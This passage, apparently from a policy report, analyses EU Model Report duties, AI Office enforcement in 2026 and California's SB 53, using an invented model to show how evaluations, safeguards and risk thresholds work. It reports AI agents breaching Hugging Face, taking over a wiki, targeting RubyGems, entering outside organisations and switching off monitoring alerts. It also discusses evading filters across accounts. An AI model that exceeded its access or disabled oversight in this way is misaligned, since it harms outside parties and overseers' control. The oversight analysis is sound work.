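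Measure 7.3, by far the longest, covers the evidence. Providers describe how they identified the risks, what they assumed about the model's use, and how likely and how severe they think each harm is. They supply "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", with the tasks, the scoring and any comparison with human performance. This makes it harder to report only favourable results, though the provider still judges which results are relevant. Providers also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model is fully elicited, meaning that testers have done all they can to bring out its abilities. The testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. For example, if criminals would connect Linnet to hacking software, the testers must do the same.

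For each relevant evaluation, the provider attaches at least five random samples of what the model received and what it produced. These might show that the test software crashed, or that the provider recorded a refusal as inability. Five samples are few for this purpose, because if 10 of 100 runs contain such a fault, there is a 58 per cent chance that none of the five does. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with thirty the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

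Measure 7.3 also requires providers to report what access and resources the testers had. The chapter treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and a reassuring result from a team that had three days would deserve less weight. The provider must describe every safeguard, how well it withstands attempts to defeat it, and its limits. One limit the chapter gives as an example is that training a model on samples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The provider must also describe its security against theft in similar detail and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

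Under Measure 7.4, the provider includes any available reports from independent external evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality permits, and explains why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must show either that the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or that it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Independent evaluators have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, so a testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to qualify. The AI Office held a workshop on these requirements and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

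Measure 7.5 requires the report to describe developments that affect risk management more widely, for example that people can no longer easily follow the model's written reasoning. Measure 7.6 requires providers to update the report whenever something seriously undermines the case for release. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

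Measure 7.7 requires the provider to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security laws require otherwise. The provider may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must send an interim report at once. The interim report must give the reasons for release and any wider changes in risk, but not the test results. The provider does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. The public may therefore be using the model for up to three weeks while the AI Office has the provider's conclusion but not the evidence for it.

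### One misuse risk, from scenario to decision

Suppose Linnet has crossed the threshold and its provider is writing the part of the report on cyberattacks. The provider needs a measurable tier of capability and takes one from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which was written for developers to adapt by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model reaches this tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards METR pairs with them may not be enough. Linnet's provider adds a safety margin of ten percentage points, so it treats the tier as reached once Linnet succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The figures for Linnet in the table are invented.

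| Step | What Linnet's provider writes | Who outside the company could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Five criminals with little training use Linnet to break into the records of forty hospitals and demand a ransom. | The AI Office could ask security experts whether this is realistic. |
| Test | With the safeguards off, Linnet solved 34 of 100 attempts at eight-hour challenges, failed 54 and refused 12. We count refusals as successes, which makes 46 per cent. | An external evaluator with the same access could repeat the test. The AI Office could read samples. |
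| Estimate | Without safeguards, there is a 10–20 per cent chance each year of an attack costing €100–400 million. With them, the chance is 2–5 per cent. | Nobody could confirm these numbers, but the AI Office could question the assumptions. |
| Safeguards | Linnet refuses such requests and a filter scans its answers. Only security firms that prove their identity get the version with looser refusals. | Any user could try the refusals. An external evaluator could attack the filter systematically. |
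| Remaining risk | Testers who tried to get round the safeguards solved 3 of 100 challenges. The filter misses attacks that criminals spread over several accounts. | An external evaluator could repeat the attempts. Only the provider sees activity across accounts. |
| Decision | We released Linnet because our Framework accepts a yearly chance of up to 5 per cent for damage of this size. This reasoning fails if more than 10 of 100 attempts succeed or someone steals the parameters. | The AI Office could compare the decision with the Framework. |

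Linnet's score of 46 per cent is below METR's tier but within the provider's margin, so the safeguards for that tier apply. In METR's example, these include identity checks on customers who want advanced hacking functions, and protection of the parameters against most malicious attackers. Because the provider now treats this tier as reached, its Framework must also include a higher tier that Linnet has not reached, such as solving challenges that take an expert a full week.

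The margin is thin because it covers only ordinary sampling error. In a hundred independent attempts, chance alone can move a score near 50 per cent by about ten points in either direction. Under the chapter, a margin should also allow for the possibility that criminals might get more out of Linnet than the testers did, and this one has no room for that. The AI Office could work this out from the report, but a member of the public couldn't do so after reading only that the provider had "applied an appropriate safety margin".

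The entry on remaining risk also understates the danger, because it gives the success rate of a single attempt, three in a hundred, and a patient criminal will try more than once. If each try has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, fifty tries give a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. If the provider closes an account after five tries, the chance for that account drops to 14 per cent, and the risk then depends on how easily the gang can open another. A useful report would therefore include how quickly the provider detects and bans such users, as well as the success rate of a single attempt.

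The estimate is the hardest entry to verify. Nobody has a long record of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals from which to calculate a yearly chance, and getting from "3 in 100 attempts" to "2–5 per cent a year" requires guessing how many gangs will try and how well hospitals will defend themselves. The chapter permits such uncertain estimates, as well as purely verbal ones, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Numbers are no more certain, but they are easier to challenge, because an official who thinks that ten times as many gangs will try can work out how that changes the result.

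### Watching the model after release

Some of these guesses become testable once people use the model. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor the model for as long as it is on the market, including inside their own products. They must take into account a list of example methods, such as collecting user feedback, rewarding people who find faults, searching public forums and known malware, and recording breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow. Providers can therefore use the acceptable use policy to gather evidence of misuse, whereas the documentation form requires only a link to it. If Linnet's provider bans two hundred accounts for attempted hacking in a month, it can use that evidence to correct its estimate of how many criminals are trying. But the methods are only examples, so a provider that monitors in other appropriate ways need not count breaches.

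Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the released model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning either produces. Evaluators need the version with fewer safeguards because they cannot tell from the public version alone whether Linnet is unable to break into a hospital's computers or merely refuses to. The provider publishes its criteria for selecting evaluators, but the chapter also lets the provider decide how many are "adequate", and it might exclude a persistent critic.

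Evaluators who are given access have some protection. The provider may not train its models on their tests without permission, and it may not retaliate, legally or technically, against them for testing or for publishing what they find. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which gives the provider time to repair many faults before the findings are published. The procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

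### Lighter duties for familiar models and small firms

The chapter relieves providers of some of this work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Suppose Linnet's provider releases a smaller, cheaper version called Linnet Mini. To qualify for cyberattacks, the provider must foresee no materially different way the harm could happen. Linnet Mini must also score no higher than Linnet on quick tests of general ability and hacking, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. Finally, the provider must know of no other difference, such as weaker refusals, that would materially increase the danger. Providers make this comparison separately for each risk, so Linnet Mini might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

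If Linnet Mini qualifies on every risk, the provider can skip the external evaluation before release, the free access for evaluators afterwards, the six-monthly updates and the public summary. The provider still writes a Model Report, in which it justifies the comparison. These exemptions are sensible because a company that releases a dozen variants of one model would learn little from twelve full assessments.

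A weakness of this relief is that a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as the safe reference without ever having gone through a full assessment. The provider only needs to know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Long public use has provided evidence about such models, and they are much weaker than the current leaders, so the gap probably matters less each year. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

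Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger companies, may write a less detailed Model Report to the extent that their size requires it, and may ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation and monitoring. They still have to test the model and decide whether its risks are acceptable. The exemption should stop there, because an attack on a hospital does no less harm when a small firm built the model behind it.

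### What the public sees

The public has no right to the Model Report. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and remove whatever would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary need only include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. CSET criticised this for significantly reducing public scrutiny.

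The provider is justified in keeping secret how testers got past Linnet's filter, but it could publish the 46 per cent, the 3 in 100 and the size of the safety margin without giving criminals any method. A hospital's security staff could use those numbers when deciding how quickly to replace old software. Under Measure 10.2 they might learn only that the provider had assessed the cyber risk, applied several safeguards and found the result acceptable. Providers may publish more, as some do in system cards.

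### Who decides how much risk is too much

The most serious objection to the Model Report is that the provider sets the standard it has to meet. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define their own tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. The chapter sets no maximum probability or amount of damage. Linnet's provider accepted a yearly chance of up to 5 per cent because its own Framework allowed it.

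OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how much room this leaves. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law. Under the framework, a model reaches the second of three cyber tiers when it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing obstacles to larger operations. The framework gives examples but, unlike METR's tier, no score at which the uplift becomes substantial. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that don't appear in the EU chapter. The attack in Linnet's scenario would probably cause less than $1 billion in damage. However, OpenAI treats a single test of a model's abilities as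 a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

Choices that look purely technical can matter as much as the threshold. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) gives the example of OpenAI counting refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, on the assumption that a model that declines a task could have done it. Lena considers this defensible, but still a choice about which error to prefer. Linnet's provider made the same choice. Had it counted the 12 refusals as failures, Linnet would have scored 34 per cent, below the 40 per cent at which the safeguards apply. The provider could then have released Linnet without identity checks after the same hundred attempts, and still have followed its Framework exactly.

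In response to the objection, CSET argues that providers choose their tolerance for risk but must fix it in advance, so they can't relax it when a profitable release is at stake. Before the Code, according to CSET, almost no company had defined acceptable risk. Providers must also make the tiers measurable and justify to the AI Office how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

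This answer works better against a threshold that moves than against one that was too lax from the start. A provider can still move a threshold by revising its Framework, but it has to record how and why in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, so it could hardly do so unnoticed. If the threshold was always too lax, the AI Office would have to argue that the provider's justification is inadequate, with no official figure for comparison.

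It could compare providers with each other instead. If four companies require identity checks at 40 per cent and a fifth waits until 70 per cent, the fifth should explain why. Such comparisons are difficult at present. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, found that the rules leave providers "considerable discretion" and that their methods, baselines and formats differ. Its recommendations include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological weapons, a named response for each capability threshold, and reports on how well safeguards withstand misuse. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments, and that providers record their decision at each one. The list would have a separate entry for the treatment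 of refusals.

Neither proposal would have the regulator set the threshold. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast, and his view seems right for now. A limit based on eight-hour hacking challenges could be out of date within a year, and a company that knows its model well may choose a better one. But leaving the choice to providers is only safe if someone at the AI Office has the time and skill to dispute it. When the drafters finished the chapter in 2025, they supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel.

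The AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), which an employee could use to report that a company had left an alarming test out of its Model Report. Several civil society groups, and researchers including Stuart Russell, still consider the AI Office too dependent on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including evaluation results.

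## The European Commission's first information requests in 2026

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the European Commission could not fine a provider that ignored them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

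### From a letter to a recall

The mildest of the Commission's new powers is to request documents. Under Article 91, which RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* reproduces, the Commission may demand the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. It can therefore ask for much more than the fields of the documentation form. If Linnet's provider has written thirteen words on intended uses, the AI Office can request the test results behind them. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request.

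Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model after consulting the AI Board. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can do so if the documents it requested were not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate the systemic risks of one of the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. If Linnet is below the threshold for systemic risk, only the first ground applies, so the AI Office must request documents and find them insufficient before it can test Linnet. Documents that look complete might therefore delay a test even if they are wrong about the model.

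Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to carry out a neglected duty, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Normally it first holds a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding. For example, Linnet's provider might promise to retest its filter every month. A recall would be less effective if thousands of people had already downloaded the model's parameters.

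The Commission can also fine providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

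The same maximum applies to a provider that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a request. This partly makes up for the lack of an explicit rule that the documentation form must be complete and correct, but it covers only answers to formal requests. If Linnet's provider leaves an alarming test out of a Model Report that it sends unprompted, the AI Office would probably have to show that the omission breaches another duty under the Act. The Commission can fine the provider for omitting the same test from an answer that should have included it, without showing any other breach. The AI Office therefore has a reason to request information formally even when a company has already volunteered it.

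It is less clear how quickly a company that doesn't respond could be fined. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission would first send a second request, and the company would risk a fine only if it ignored that one too.

### What the Commission asked

Reports give different dates for the first requests because the Commission sent them before it announced them. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv about them that week. The Spanish blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed at its midday briefing on 1 September that more than thirty providers had received requests.

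Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described two tracks, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv counts more than thirty companies on the copyright track alone, while later reports give the same figure as the total for both tracks. The Commission has not said how many companies it questioned about safety.

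The questions on safety are known only in outline. According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure against theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor how models are used after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

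The AI Office asked about the work that a provider must do before it can describe its model reliably, which is a sensible place to start. As far as is known, the Commission did not ask what a model does badly or which misuses its provider foresees; the question about monitoring comes closest to that. If Linnet's provider gave outside evaluators two days and keeps no count of the accounts it bans for fraud, its description of misuse deserves little trust, even if it is well written.

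In August, Virkkunen said that the request on safety had not gone to every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them. In mid-September, Cornelißen noted that the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. A month later, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies.

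According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests belonged to the August batch. The AI Office still lacked documents it wanted even though both companies had signed the Code of Practice and were in regular contact with it.

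### Tips from outside

An information request works best when the AI Office already knows what to ask for, and other people can tip it off through three channels. The whistleblower channel opened in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists its eligible users, who include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies and can report anonymously. A secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. If an employee revealed a test, the AI Office could then formally request the results.

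The channel for downstream providers offers less protection. They must complain under their own names, and PPC Land points out that the accused company can see the file when it exercises its right to defend itself. The firm that built a hiring tool on Linnet should therefore assume that its supplier will find out who complained.

The third channel is a general complaints tool that anyone may use, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The tool does not cover breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties to document models and manage systemic risk. A user could complain that Linnet's own chatbot broke the Act, but not that Linnet's technical file leaves out a known fault.

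### What regulators knew about the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, the public learned of several cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) had entered or used outside systems without permission. Article 55 requires the companies behind the most capable models to report serious incidents promptly, so the cases were a test of whether those companies would tell the regulator about such events.

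| Incident | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| In July, OpenAI models compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. | OpenAI disclosed it. | Yes |
| In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months. | Outside researchers found it. | Yes, according to the Commission, which did not give the date |
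| In May, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. | Outside researchers published it on 11 September. | None by 18 September |
| An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. | Anthropic disclosed it. | Unclear |

The Hugging Face case is the clearest evidence that OpenAI notified the EU. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

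Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted a report. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said the company had not reported the incident. The confirmation is better evidence because it comes from a named official. But Regnier would not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly or only after the researchers had published.

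A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It says it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly.

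The rules allow such a reading. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As The Next Web points out, nobody stole anything through the wiki or has shown measurable harm, so it is hard to say which deadline applied, if either did. A regulator would still want to know about an agent that behaves in unintended ways without doing damage, because the next one may do damage.

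Lawyers also disagree about how the Act applies to models that are not yet on sale. The Act mostly regulates products on the market, but OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that it never released. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This reading is more useful for safety, because companies are still finding out what a model can do while they test it, but a court may have to decide whether the Act's text supports it.

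### What a document request can establish

The answer to a request can show what a provider knew and when. Suppose Linnet's technical file from March lists invented court rulings as a limitation, but the documentation customers received in April does not mention them. The AI Office could find the omission by comparing the two documents. It could also learn that a promised test never took place.

Documents alone cannot show how Linnet behaves. If its provider reports that testers got past the safeguards in 3 of 100 attempts, the AI Office can check that figure only against the provider's own records. The figure could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the testers were weak. To find out whether better testers would succeed 30 times, somebody needs access to the model to attack it again. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5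 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both.

A provider also cannot report incidents it has not noticed. The Next Web observes that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents on the German wiki. If the AI Office had asked OpenAI for a list of incidents at the time, OpenAI might have answered honestly and still omitted the wiki.

Little is known about what the requests have achieved. The companies' replies do not appear to be public, and the Commission had apparently not announced a finding or a fine against a model provider by early December 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, considers the requests necessary but "not enough to enforce the AI Act". Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin doubts that even restricting a model would achieve much, because its provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit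 suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and possibly restricting models' access to the internet until the provider has fixed the problem.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but that the Commission still has to give it the "political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately", along with fines large enough to deter companies. The staff numbers support the point about resources. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had supported a safety unit of 100. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement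 posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

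## California's transparency report and other American rules

California makes developers publish some of what the EU collects in confidence. Since 1 January 2026, the state law SB 53 has required the developer of a very large model to post a transparency report on its website by the time it releases the model. The report must include the model's intended uses and the general restrictions on its use. Developers with high revenue must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks. The law does not require anyone to list a model's limitations or foreseeable misuses.

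### A narrower law after a veto

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and convened experts to propose an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". A Carnegie Endowment study, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains how SB 53 applies it. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

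The legislature removed much of the bill's oversight before passing it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it even after these changes.

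### What goes into the report

The law applies to frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Every developer of such a model must publish seven items: the developer's website address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use. If Linnet had crossed the threshold, its provider could meet the last two requirements by stating that Linnet is for office work, study and programming, and that nobody may use it for fraud. The EU's documentation form lets a provider list either intended or prohibited uses, whereas California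 requires both and makes them public.

A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer's transparency report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took under its own safety framework. The developer can report that no third-party evaluators took part, and it need not publish the findings of any that did.

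These items do not include a list of limitations, and the publication duties cover capabilities only where they could pose a catastrophic risk. Linnet's provider may therefore leave out the invented court rulings. It may also leave out the scam e-mails, except so far as its restrictions on use forbid them. Developers can put the required information in a system card. Many system cards describe weaknesses, but the statute only encourages developers to go beyond the minimum.

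A developer must also publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. Large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. If Linnet's provider loosened the refusals without retraining the model, the provider's own definition might determine whether it had to publish a new report.

### Which misuses count as catastrophic

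SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
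- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form and from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

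The table applies the definition to some invented cases.

| What might happen | Is it a catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Fraudsters use Linnet's e-mails to take $2 billion from pensioners over a year, a few thousand dollars at a time. | No. Each theft is far below the threshold, and people run the fraud. |
| A patient takes a dangerous dose on Linnet's advice. | No. One person is hurt, and the case fits none of the three kinds of conduct. |
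| A student uses Linnet to make sexual images of a classmate. | No, for the same reasons. |
| Criminals direct Linnet step by step in an attack on forty hospitals, and 60 patients die. | Probably not. The deaths exceed the threshold, but humans oversaw the attack. |
| A Linnet agent carries out the same attack without human oversight. | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable and material. |
| Linnet gives a group expert help with a nerve agent that could kill hundreds. | Yes, unless the same help is publicly available in a similar form. |

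The fourth row is the most surprising, because AI-assisted hacking by people is among the misuses developers test for most carefully. The EU's chapter for the most capable models covers large-scale cyberattacks whether or not a human directs them. It also covers manipulation of large populations, which California's definition leaves out. A developer may still report on these risks, and one that sells in both markets must assess them if it has signed the chapter.

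### Promises that the state can enforce

Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased models from theft. The law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks but doesn't set the thresholds. If Linnet's provider promises identity checks for customers once the model solves 40 per cent of its hacking challenges, and then skips them, it breaks state law, even though the law doesn't itself require identity checks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

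This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to make the framework vague, because a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than one with a number in it.

Whether a company has complied with SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, but argued that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it was confident that it complied with the law. A court could settle the dispute over what OpenAI had promised by reading the framework.

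The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague agreement with them. It also asks whether a law centred on disclosure deals adequately with catastrophic risk. These criticisms may be compatible with the view that transparency is the right place to start.

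### False statements, fines and redactions

Under SB 53, no frontier developer may tell the public or officials anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks that its models pose or how it manages them. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the transparency report, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post. It does not cover statements about ordinary limitations. If Linnet's provider falsely advertised that Linnet never invents court rulings, a customer would have to rely on false advertising laws instead.

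A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that a filter worked but never had it tested might meet the good-faith condition without meeting the reasonableness one. The exception is fair to developers who make honest forecasts about a technology they only partly understand. It also requires the state to show more than that a reassuring statement turned out to be wrong.

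Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under these provisions, and only large developers face them. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that maximum is 0.005 per cent of turnover, while the EU's is 3 per cent. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, and if a court counted each misleading statement separately, the total could be much larger.

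Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the transparency report only has to contain summaries, and it is unclear whether leaving an unfavorable result out of a summary counts as redaction.

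### Models the public never sees

A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available for outsiders to use. A model used only inside the company does not require a report, even if it writes most of the company's code. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

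SB 53 does not specify what information about the models the summaries should contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest four priorities for developers to report: which worrying behaviours they monitor and what they plan to do about them, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public ones, which safeguards apply, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last is a good figure for officials to request because they could see whether it falls from one quarter to the next.

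### The first year of enforcement

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also tested SB 53's duty to report serious incidents. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. An earlier version of the bill had covered more incidents that caused no harm. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

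An incident is reportable even without injury if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That seems closer to the definition than the Hugging Face attack, though whether it qualifies would depend on whether the agents had deceived anyone and how dangerous the episode was. Incident reports are confidential, and the first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027.

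Attorney General Rob Bonta has mainly used older laws against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued it on 16 November. The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes, so the case may still involve SB 53.

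The lawsuit nevertheless concerns whether a developer's declarations were true. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had left their test environment. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI replied that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

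Four days earlier, several non-profit organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order instead. By early December, California had apparently not collected any penalty under SB 53 itself.

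### How strong the temptation to mislead is

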